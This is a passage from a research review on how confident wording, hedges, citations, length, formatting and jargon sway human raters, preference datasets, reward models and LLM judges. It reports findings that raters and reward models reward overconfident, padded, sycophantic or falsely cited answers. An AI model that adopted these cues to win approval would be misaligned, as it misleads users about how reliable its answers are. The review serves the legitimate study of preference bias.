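A cleaner test would hold the answer fixed and change only the confidence expressed in it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, came close to this with academic multiple-choice questions and short trivia questions. They took a model's answer and had the model write explanations stating that it was not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Some explanations were long and others short, and in a third version the model wrote only "I am sure that the answer is [A]" or a less certain equivalent. The 179 participants estimated the probability that the answer was right.

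Each step up in stated certainty raised the estimates for all three models in the experiment (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) and for both kinds of question. In every comparison, the results were more than 100 times as probable if wording affected the estimates as if it did not.

The answers without explanations are good counterfactual pairs, but those with explanations can differ in more than how confident they sound. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it argued that the carts might be moving in different directions. Readers who trusted that version less may have been reacting to the bad argument.

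Longer explanations also raised participants' estimates but did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a participant gives a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. In an earlier experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, they averaged about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest.

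Relying on how confident an answer sounds is sensible if the wording is informative. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by analysing only the cases in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's internal probability. In these cases, participants' estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because even when they recognised a doubtful answer, they rarely knew a better one.

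These results give good reason to think that "I am not sure" by itself lowers people's estimates of how likely an answer is to be correct. A rater who mainly wants correct answers will presumably rate such an answer lower, though someone might still prefer it for its honesty.

### Plain answers pass for confident ones

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put multiple-choice questions to nine models in 2023. When the prompt did not ask the models to express confidence or uncertainty, only 5% of answers included wording such as "I am sure" or "I think".

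In a study of how people interpret such wording, 25 Americans read hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin. These openings omitted the city's name, so participants could judge only the wording. They chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

| Opening words | Participants who relied on the reply |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
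| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

On average, participants relied on 89% of Marvin's openings that expressed certainty and 10% of those that expressed doubt. They relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", 86% of the time. Explicitly claiming certainty therefore barely increased reliance, while expressing doubt nearly eliminated it. The average for doubt is probably lower than everyday hedging would produce, because many of the phrases tested combined an admission of uncertainty with "maybe". A milder phrase such as "I think it's" roughly halved reliance. With only 25 people, each person's choice moves a figure in the table by four percentage points.

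Paying attention to hedges was reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues asked the nine models to express how sure they were, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. At these rates, if a confident answer is paired with a doubtful one and exactly one is right, the confident answer is right about 71% of the time. But people who rely on nearly nine in ten confident answers, when almost half are wrong, give confidence far too much weight.

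In another experiment, 75 participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen correctly. For a third of them, Marvin was well calibrated: its confident answers were always right and its hedged answers were always wrong. This group chose correctly 97% of the time. Others saw Marvin make five confident errors during the first 20 rounds. They chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% of the time afterwards, even though Marvin's wording was reliable by then. Participants who had instead seen Marvin hedge five correct answers recovered to 98%. Confident errors therefore had a worse lasting effect on how people used the wording than needless hedges did. Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so ordinary users might learn more slowly.

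People may read a plain answer as confident partly because a machine wrote it. Colombatto and Fleming found that people attribute more confidence to AI systems than to humans, even when both behave identically. This illusion appeared in decisions about visual perception and general knowledge, and was weaker in more subjective decisions, such as naming an emotion. It stemmed from participants' prior beliefs about the agent's abilities. Raters comparing two model answers should assume this extra confidence in both, so it can't explain why they prefer one. It might explain why "I'm sure" adds so little, since readers already assume the model is confident.

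Readers can also trust an AI answer for reasons that have little to do with stated confidence. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected health questions and doctors' replies from an online forum and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer the same questions. Four physicians assessed GPT-3's answers, and the researchers then sorted these into high- and low-accuracy groups. In one experiment, 96 participants rated answers without knowing their source.

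| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 |

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (NEJM AI, 2025), the only statistically significant lead was that of the high-accuracy AI answers over the doctors' answers. It is still worrying that the low-accuracy AI answers did about as well as the doctors', and that participants said they would be about as likely to follow either.

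The result provides little evidence about confident wording, because Shekar and colleagues did not vary it. In one of their examples, the doctor answers a question about lung surgery with just "No", while GPT-3 suggests that the operation may help but does not guarantee it. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which might account for much of the difference in trust. Doctors volunteer on the forum, and PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that they were probably trying to be useful, not to write their best or most thorough answer. The "low accuracy" answers also varied in quality, because the group included any answer that one physician called accurate and the other three rated "maybe".

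### Hedges in preference data and a reward model

People who find a hedged answer less reliable do not necessarily vote against it. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for the same kinds of wording in four public preference datasets that the open project OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model.

| Wording in the text | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
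| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Hedges and expressions of certainty were both slightly more common in rejected texts. Since every pair has one winner and one loser, these shares imply that a text with a hedge won about 47% of the time and a text with an expression of certainty about 48%. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs directly, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. But they chose plain texts 9% more often than texts that expressed certainty. Raters therefore disliked hedging but did not favour explicit certainty over plain wording. This fits the experiment with Marvin, in which a plain reply already counted as confident.

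The preference against hedges in these datasets is small, and some of it may be justified. An answer that says "I'm not sure" may also be less complete or less accurate, as the 32% accuracy of the hedged answers suggests. The datasets compare whole answers that differ in many ways, rather than pairs that differ only in hedging. One dataset is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests that people may not have made all the preference judgments.

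OpenAssistant's reward model had much stronger preferences about wording than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with replies in 30 different wordings. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. For replies with exactly these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the plain one a 96% chance of beating the certain one, and the certain one a 94% chance of beating the hedged one.

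The short replies probably explain some of the difference. A phrase such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" makes up most of a one-line reply about a capital city, but only a small part of a long answer. A direct factual question may also call for a plain reply more than most prompts do. The order of the three scores is therefore better evidence than their size. That order broadly matches how much people relied on each kind of reply from Marvin, except that they relied on plain and certain replies almost equally.

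That order could also help explain a puzzling result from Zhou and colleagues, who compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 before and after RLHF. The models expressed doubt more often than certainty before RLHF, but did the opposite afterwards. This is an odd result of training on people's choices if people do not favour explicit certainty. But most of the prompts in this comparison asked the model to express how sure it was, which discouraged plain answers with neither kind of wording. A reward model with the scores above scores certainty much higher than doubt. It scores plain answers higher still, and the models usually gave those when the prompt did not ask how sure they were.

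Raters' preferences may not be the only reason models sound confident. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it may continue with whatever text best fits that answer, and so produce an assertive explanation. This tendency would come from predicting text, even without feedback from raters.

Hosking and colleagues also found possible evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when the two had similar quality scores. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. The models differed in size and training data, and Command had also learned from preference scores, though by a different method. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere. The comparison still shows that quality and assertiveness can vary separately.

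All of these models are now several generations old, and their error rates and phrasing no longer describe current models. Raters' reactions to wording probably change more slowly, though people who use chat assistants every day may have learned to read the assistants' answers differently. Overconfidence has remained a concern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, worked to narrow a calibration gap between base models and instruction-tuned models.

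### Choosing a falsehood over an admission

In the experiments above, a rater could mistake a wrong answer for a right one. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) removed that possibility by telling participants beforehand which answer was false. They showed people two ChatGPT answers to a question about an event too recent for the model to know about. One answer admitted that ChatGPT might not know, and the other stated something false. The 71 participants still picked the falsehood in 247 of 355 choices (70%).

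A confident tone did not fool these participants. The false answer also had content, whereas the admission left the question open, and people could interpret being asked which they preferred as being asked which looked more like an answer. The experiment shows that people may reward a model for answering when it shouldn't, but it does not isolate the effect of sounding sure.

A second group of 80 people made the same kind of choice and then had to judge whether a sentence in the answer they had picked was true. If they got it wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. Each person did this five times, so they could expect the question from the second pair onwards. They still chose the falsehood 68% of the time. The truth question may have had more effect in a related pair of experiments, where one version of an answer marked its true and false statements and the other left them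 unmarked. People chose the unmarked version 60% of the time without a truth question and 51% of the time with one. Participants commented that the marks helped with fact-checking but that the unmarked text looked neater.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 68%. The same participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 to the statement that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information, and 1.25 to the statement that it should provide information even if incorrect. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare them to people who believe in healthy food and buy junk food. Some participants may also have answered carelessly, although 85% of those who chose the falsehood judged the test sentence correctly. The results by education are strange too, because people with a bachelor's degree made nearly all the choices for the falsehood, while the other two education groups chose it only 8 times out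 of 54. That breakdown doesn't quite match the totals elsewhere in the paper. The significance tests also treated each participant's five choices as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

For comparison, the researchers gave ChatGPT the participants' ages, genders and education levels and asked it to choose in their place. It picked the admission 71% of the time without the truth question and 87% with it, so it chose the falsehoods less often than the participants did.

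None of this tests what happens when raters judge truth before they choose. Hosking and colleagues provide some evidence, because their crowdworkers marked errors before scoring overall quality. Those scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than did the scores of raters who had seen no list of errors. Checking may have made the errors matter more to the crowdworkers, or they may have wanted their scores to agree with the errors they had just marked. Either way, checking first can lower the score only for errors that the rater finds, and these crowdworkers missed most of the false statements.

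Of these tests, Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' experiments with admissions of ignorance also come closest to testing sincerity. Participants commented that such admissions increased their trust in ChatGPT, but they chose the false answer most of the time. A sign of honesty can evidently make a model seem more trustworthy without making its answer more popular, in which case a rating of the answer would not capture the gain in trust.

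A fairer test would keep the content the same. Raters could compare "Venus is the hottest planet" with "Venus is the hottest planet. I said Mercury earlier, and I was wrong." The studies by Bar-Or Nirman, Hosking, Zhou, Steyvers and their colleagues did not vary an apology or an admitted mistake in this way. Some of Marvin's openings sounded candid, such as "I don't know, maybe it's", which only 4% of participants relied on. But that phrase casts doubt on the answer it introduces, so it was sensible for participants to look the answer up. Admitting a mistake that the model has since corrected need not cast doubt on the new answer, and might even suggest that the model has checked it.

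## How citations, figures and length affect votes

Citations, exact figures and extra length are harder to isolate than a phrase like "I am sure", because they usually add content to the answer. Researchers have mostly studied these cues in existing votes, using statistics to separate the effect of a cue from that of the rest of the answer.

### Style control

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to visitors' votes, which gives each model a strength score. A model can earn a high score with better answers, but perhaps also with longer or more heavily formatted ones. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group then running the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds the difference between the two answers in some feature to the formula:

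$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z\big)$$

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in the feature between their answers, and γ is the feature's coefficient. The fit estimates the strengths and the coefficient together from the votes. When the two models are equally strong and γ is small, each 0.1 of γ adds about 2.5 percentage points to the chance that the answer one unit higher on the feature will win.

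LMSYS calculates z by dividing the difference between the two answers' values for a feature, such as length, by the sum of those values. A 20-token difference therefore gives a z of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. LMSYS then rescales the values so that the coefficients of different features can be compared.

In an invented example, models A and B each answer 400 questions like the one about the hottest planet. B always answers plainly, as in "Venus." A answers plainly on 100 questions and wins 40 of those votes. On the other 300, A adds a source, as in "Venus, according to NASA's planetary fact sheet", and wins 165. A wins 205 of the 400 votes in total, so an ordinary ranking puts it slightly ahead.

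Let z be 1 when only A gives a source and 0 when neither does. In the pairs without a source, the strength difference is ln(40/60), or −0.41. In the pairs with a source, the strength difference plus γ is ln(165/135), or 0.20, so γ is 0.61. After style control, B is the stronger model, and A's lead comes from its citations.

But the same votes could come from people who ignore citations. Suppose B is right 70% of the time, and A is right 80% of the time when it cites a source and 50% when it doesn't, perhaps because it cites one only when it has found a page that settles the question. If the models' errors are unrelated, and voters choose the right answer when exactly one is right and otherwise choose at random, A wins 55% of the pairs with a source and 40% of those without, the same rates as above. The fit would still return 0.61, even though the citations had no effect on the votes. Style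 control can adjust only for measured features, and on a voting site nobody checks most of the answers for correctness.

### Length and formatting

LMSYS applied the method to the number of tokens, lists, headers and bold phrases in each answer. When the fit included only the formatting features, lists had a coefficient of 0.111. Adding length cut it to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them. Length had a coefficient of 0.267 on its own and 0.249 with the formatting features included. A coefficient of 0.249 gives the longer answer about a 56% chance of winning when the two models are equally strong.

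An advantage of that size can rearrange a leaderboard, because many models are close together. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th after the adjustment and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena, as the site later called itself, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

The smaller models' lower ranks do not prove that voters had overrated them. LMSYS calls its analysis observational and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. An experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which used longer and shorter explanations of the same answer, is better evidence that length persuades by itself.

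Adjusting for length can also hide the effect of another cue. Adding a figure makes an answer longer, as when "Venus" becomes "Venus, which averages 464 °C". A fit that holds length fixed compares the answer with the figure to an equally long answer without one. This helps show what figures add beyond length, but it leaves out any votes they gain by making the answer longer.

Whereas LMSYS chose its features in advance, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a program to find features in seven preference datasets. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one list from the other in each pair. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complex data into a few recurring parts, to reduce these differences to 32 features, of which about four were active in a typical pair. One language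 model described each feature in words, and another checked the descriptions on new pairs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Reddit | Definitive and unqualified | +8 |
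| Community Alignment | Depends on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |

Raters on Reddit favored a confident style, but raters in PRISM, who often discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, disliked it. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, raters disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or avoided the question. This fits the dislike of hedging that Zhou and colleagues found, but the result doesn't separate the two behaviors, and raters have good reason to mark down an answer that avoids the question.

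The 19 points for formatting seem inconsistent with LMSYS's small coefficients partly because LMSYS divided formatting among three features, and because the 19 points compare answers on opposite sides of the formatting feature, which can be a larger gap than one unit. Movva and colleagues' regression also didn't control for which model wrote the answer. If stronger models format more heavily, the 19 points partly reflect those models' other strengths.

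People also differ in the formatting they prefer. In the Community Alignment dataset, using paragraphs instead of bullet points was the most disliked feature, and answers that did so lost 48 points. Even so, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the dataset's raters prefer paragraphs.

They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might dominate those votes and their method would probably not detect it. Their results therefore show what people like only when there is no single right answer, so we can't use them to estimate how often formatting or a firm tone makes up for being wrong.

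### Citations in Search Arena

Search Arena was a tab on the Chatbot Arena site where both models could search the web and cite what they found. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) collected 12,652 votes there between March and May 2025, from conversations in about 70 languages. They included features of the answers in the Bradley-Terry fit, as LMSYS did. The last column below is for two equally strong models, with one answer one unit higher on the feature.

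| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all prompts | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | |

The citation count mattered most for requests for analysis and had no significant effect on requests for practical guidance. Length may explain part of the overall coefficient of 0.209, because longer answers have more room for citations and Miroyan and colleagues do not say that they held length fixed when estimating it. If differences in length and in citation count had a correlation of about 0.6, the preference for length could produce roughly the whole coefficient. They did fit length, citation count and type of source jointly to adjust the models'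 scores, which brought the scores closer together.

More worryingly, an answer with extra irrelevant citations was about as likely to win as one with the same number of extra supporting citations. Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request, downloaded the cited pages, and had a Gemini model split the answers into claims and label each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Technical problems reduced the sample to around 780 conversations. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations were nearly equal, and the researchers conclude that users do not distinguish between the two.

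That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data. A language model assigned the labels, although human experts checked some of them, and it had to fit partly relevant pages into one of only three categories. Among the irrelevant cases, the researchers found invented connections, but also pages on related subjects and claims that strayed slightly from the source. A claim can be true and useful even if its citation doesn't support it, so a voter might have had good reason to choose the answer. Both counts also rise with the number of claims in an answer.

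Contradicting citations had no significant effect in either direction, so the result doesn't show that voters noticed and penalized them. There may have been too little data to detect an effect, since the fit used 780 conversations and presumably few of them contained such citations.

The kind of source mattered less than the number. With the number of citations held fixed, links to technical sites, blogs and social media had small positive coefficients, from 0.057 to 0.073, while links to Wikipedia had a negative coefficient of −0.071. People were evidently not just rewarding sources with a reputation for authority. Miroyan and colleagues read the rejected answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for news.

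The votes also had little to do with accuracy on simple facts. Miroyan and colleagues gave ten of the models 500 short factual questions, and all ten answered between 89% and 93% correctly. Yet a Perplexity model with 91.8% accuracy won 67% of its votes on Search Arena, while an OpenAI model with 91.2% accuracy won 29%. The gap was just as wide on prompts that asked for facts or summaries of them. Something other than accuracy on easy questions must explain the gap, which could be surface cues, thoroughness or better reasoning.

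### Adding citations at random

An experimenter can avoid these problems by deciding which answers get citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers shortened the answers to at most three sentences and randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. The citations were either relevant search results or links left over from other participants' questions.

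Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when the links were random, although people trusted random links less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The researchers added the citations after GPT-4 had written its answer, so the citations could not have improved the answer.

Each citation appeared as a small numeral, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. Random and relevant links looked the same until then. The lower trust in random links should therefore come mainly from people who checked, unless the groups differed by chance. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%, and trusted those answers less. Checking may have exposed bad links, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. People shown five citations were more likely to check, which might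 be one reason five citations raised trust no more than one did.

The study measured trust in single answers, not votes between two answers. Its comparison of zero, one and five citations also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people. Still, it is direct evidence that a citation can raise trust without improving the answer, and it makes a similar effect in Search Arena more plausible.

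### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

Scientists' votes show the opposite pattern. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a site where 102 researchers chose between two cited answers to scientific questions. With other features held fixed, being one standard deviation ahead in number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. Being one standard deviation ahead in variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points, though that estimate is only just distinguishable from zero.

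Diversity is measured by Shannon entropy, which reflects how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. Four citations to one paper score 0 bits, while four citations to four papers score 2 bits, as do eight citations that mention each of four papers twice. So in Hou and colleagues' fit, an answer with more citations but equal diversity may be repeating its sources, and scientists who disliked such answers were not necessarily objecting to extra evidence. But an answer one standard deviation ahead on both citation count and diversity would still come out about 1.8 points behind, so repetition may not be the whole explanation.

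The coefficient of 0.209 in Search Arena corresponds to a gain of about 5 points, so the gap between the two studies is about 9 points. Differences in statistical analysis probably explain some of this gap. Hou and colleagues controlled for length, source diversity and an estimate of unique content, all of which could contribute to the Search Arena coefficient.

SciArena gave both models the same retrieved documents, so an answer with more citations had not drawn on a wider search. In Search Arena, each model did its own searching, so more citations could be a sign of better research. One Perplexity model won 64% of its votes when set to use more search material and 58% at the medium setting. Voters who preferred the first version for its thoroughness, without noticing its citations, would still contribute to a positive coefficient for citations.

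The researchers and Search Arena's visitors both had access to the cited sources, the visitors through clickable links, so access alone does not explain the difference. More people in one group may have used it. Ding and colleagues' participants rarely looked even at a web address. Researchers reading about their own subject may recognise a paper from the author and year alone, and so can judge a citation without opening it. The subject may also matter, since a list of references is normal in a scientific answer but may look like extra effort in an answer about laptops. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. One way to do so would be to show both kinds of rater the same answers, with citations added or removed at random.

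Hou and colleagues found effects in the same direction in a smaller dataset, ResearchQA, where diversity added 11.7 points and citation count subtracted 6.5. They had only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models, and their fit had no term for which model wrote the answer. If one model was better and also cited a wider variety of papers, the fit would attribute some of its advantage to diversity. The same problem may explain why length had an effect of 21 points there but no significant effect on SciArena.

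ResearchQA provides evidence that expert raters look at references. Some answers used a citation number that was missing from the reference list, or listed a paper that the text never cited. An answer with one standard deviation more of these mismatches than its rival was 10 percentage points less likely to win. Raters can spot a mismatch without opening any source, so this result doesn't show that they verified the claims.

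### LLM judges and citations

Hou and colleagues also had four open models judge the same pairs. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general-purpose models, and Skywork was trained specifically to judge answers. None of the models could open the cited sources. The table gives the SciArena results in percentage points, with "n.s." for effects that were not significant.

| Judge | More diverse sources | More citations | Longer answer | More unique content |
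|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

All four judges favoured diverse sources more strongly than the researchers did. This could be partly because people's votes are less consistent, which would shrink every effect in the first row. But inconsistency can't explain why length clearly affected three judges' choices and not the researchers', or why the effect of citation count differed so much between judges. Length didn't affect Skywork's choices, which suggests that training a model as a judge can remove one bias, but citation count affected its choices by far the most.

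Instructions did little to change the preference for length. When Hou and colleagues told the judges not to let length influence them, at least 97% of each judge's decisions stayed the same.

On ResearchQA, the researchers also damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair without changing the answer itself. Replacing publication years with wrong ones or shuffling the words in the titles made all four judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that they no longer matched the titles, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. A judge without web access can see that a title is scrambled but can hardly notice a wrong address.

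All four judges penalised random wrong years from the past more heavily than future dates, even though a reference dated in the future cannot be real. They may have been reacting to how old the sources looked, although no judge showed a significant preference for recent papers in the SciArena votes. The three general-purpose models also did not clearly penalise mismatched citations, whereas the human experts did.

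### Exact figures and specific details

Raters could compare "Venus, which averages 464 °C" with "Venus, which averages well over 400 °C". Both are true and about equally long, so raters who preferred the first would be favoring precision. A matching pair that gave the wrong answer, Mercury, would show whether an exact figure helps wrong answers too. Hosking, Steyvers, Zhou, Miroyan, Hou, Movva and their colleagues did not run this test on model answers, and if anyone else has, the result is not well known. The claim that exact figures win votes therefore rests on indirect evidence and on research showing that human speakers seem more confident when they give precise estimates.

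In a second experiment, Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary arena with and without web search, and hid the citations so they could not affect votes. Over 544 votes, neither version had a significant lead, but on factual lookups people preferred the one with search. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that its precise data, dates and names made the difference. They had language models compare samples of the answers to these questions, and 54% of those written with search contained exact specifics, compared with 41% of those without, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Web search also makes answers to factual questions more accurate, so people may have preferred accuracy rather than precision.

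Movva and colleagues found that raters favored direct, relevant answers across their datasets, by as much as 36 points in Community Alignment. One feature they compared between datasets was a direct, concrete answer with specific details. This feature combines detail with directness, and an answer can be direct and concrete without containing any numbers.

Readers may also think a figure needs proof. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which one ought to have a citation. People chose sentences containing numbers 62% of the time. This suggests some caution towards unsupported figures, but the question directed attention to evidence, and raters who are only asked which answer is better get no such reminder.

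## Technical vocabulary and the gap between raters and reward models

Technical words can make an answer seem expert, and in Hosking and colleagues' study, quality scores rose with complexity. That correlation doesn't show whether the scores reflected the vocabulary or the knowledge that often comes with it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by rewriting answers. They gave the same pairs to people, reward models and LLM judges, so their results can show whether a reward model's preferences match those of the people it is supposed to imitate.

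### Rewriting an answer twice

To test for a preference for jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a procedure called RATE, in which GPT-4o rewrites an answer twice. It first adds technical words, then rewrites its own text to remove them. The test compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, because a language model changes other things as it rewrites. It may fix a clumsy sentence or drop a caveat, and a reward model that favours the rewrite over the original may be responding to those changes instead of the jargon.

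The original answer might be "Venus, cause the air there holds heat in." The first rewrite might be "Venus, owing to radiative forcing by its carbon dioxide atmosphere", and the second "Venus, because its carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat." Comparing the first rewrite with the original would mix the effect of jargon with the effect of better grammar. Both rewrites have the better grammar, so they differ mostly in vocabulary.

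The instruction for the second rewrite was to use common words that a non-expert could follow, so the comparison answer is deliberately plain. The jargon can be heavy, as in the paper's example about exercise, where maintaining healthy blood pressure becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis".

Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs in the same way for length, structure (mainly lists), sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many general claims instead of a few specific ones. They used 100 questions per feature. The questions for jargon, length and structure came from Chatbot Arena, those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness were about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in Britain and the United States judged the pairs for every feature except vagueness. The vagueness questions needed expertise, so the researchers judged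 those pairs themselves, knowing what they were testing.

### Skew and miscalibration

The skew rate is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of a given feature. The miscalibration rate is the share in which a model's choice differs from the human majority's. "Miscalibration" here does not refer to a mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

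Here Δs is the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it, and h is 1 if most people chose the version with the feature and 0 otherwise.

Suppose people prefer the jargon version in two pairs out of ten and a reward model prefers it in five. The skew is 20% for people and 50% for the model. If the model's five include both of the people's two, the model disagrees with people on three pairs, so its miscalibration is 30%. If the five include neither, it disagrees on seven, so its miscalibration is 70%.

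Both measures ignore how far ahead the winner is. Bharadwaj and colleagues say a good reward model's skew should be close to people's, but this is true only if people's preference depends on the question. If 70% of raters would choose the plain version in every pair, an accurate reward model would always score that version higher and have a skew of zero. A majority of three raters would still pick jargon in about 22% of pairs, by chance.

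### What people and models chose

The four reward models had all learned from the Skywork collection, a public set of 80,000 preference pairs.

| Feature added | People's skew | Reward models' skew | Reward models' miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | Well below the models' | About 61% | Over 50% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Under 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
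| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly below people's | 40.6% |

The limit for length follows from the other rows and the 39.4% average. The 20.9% figure for jargon is 19 of the 91 pairs on which raters reached a majority.

People clearly disliked unnecessary jargon. The reward models chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, slightly less than half. A model choosing it at random at that rate would disagree with people about 48% of the time, and the reward models disagreed slightly more often. Their choices therefore contained almost no information about which version people would prefer.

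The human majorities are unreliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 77.3% for jargon, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. This implies that about a third of the majorities were unanimous, compared with a quarter if three raters had each tossed a coin. For length and sycophancy, the implied shares are 16% and 22%, both below that chance rate, so a reward model's disagreement with those majorities may just reflect noise in the human votes.

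The LLM judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They differed most from people on length and vagueness, and less on jargon. They chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. These results may be more relevant than those of the four conventional models to laboratories that now use a generative reward model.

### Why jargon can win in natural data

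Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. Both answers contained jargon in 28.9% of pairs, and neither did in 40.2%. Only the chosen answer contained it in 16.8%, and only the rejected answer in 14.1%. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time.

This seems to conflict with both the dislike of jargon in the controlled pairs and the paper's headline correlations, in which more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. But those two numbers are averages over five features with very different correlations, and lists alone raise both.

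Bharadwaj and colleagues plot the correlations for jargon but don't give their values, which can be roughly estimated from the shares. If one version in each pair has the feature and the order is random, the correlation is twice the share, minus one. That gives about −0.58 for people and −0.05 for the reward models. The same calculation on the natural sample, where most pairs don't differ in jargon, gives about +0.05. The average of +0.36 should therefore not be quoted as evidence that reward models strongly favor jargon.

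The remaining conflict, between 54.4% and 20.9%, probably comes from other qualities that accompany jargon in ordinary answers. Someone who writes "radiative forcing" often knows some physics, which may improve the rest of the answer. In a controlled pair, the plain version has the same physics and is easier to read. Bharadwaj and colleagues add that a feature may be more noticeable when nothing else differs. The irrelevant neuroscience that impressed non-experts seemed to add a reason, whereas these rewrites mostly replace one word with another.

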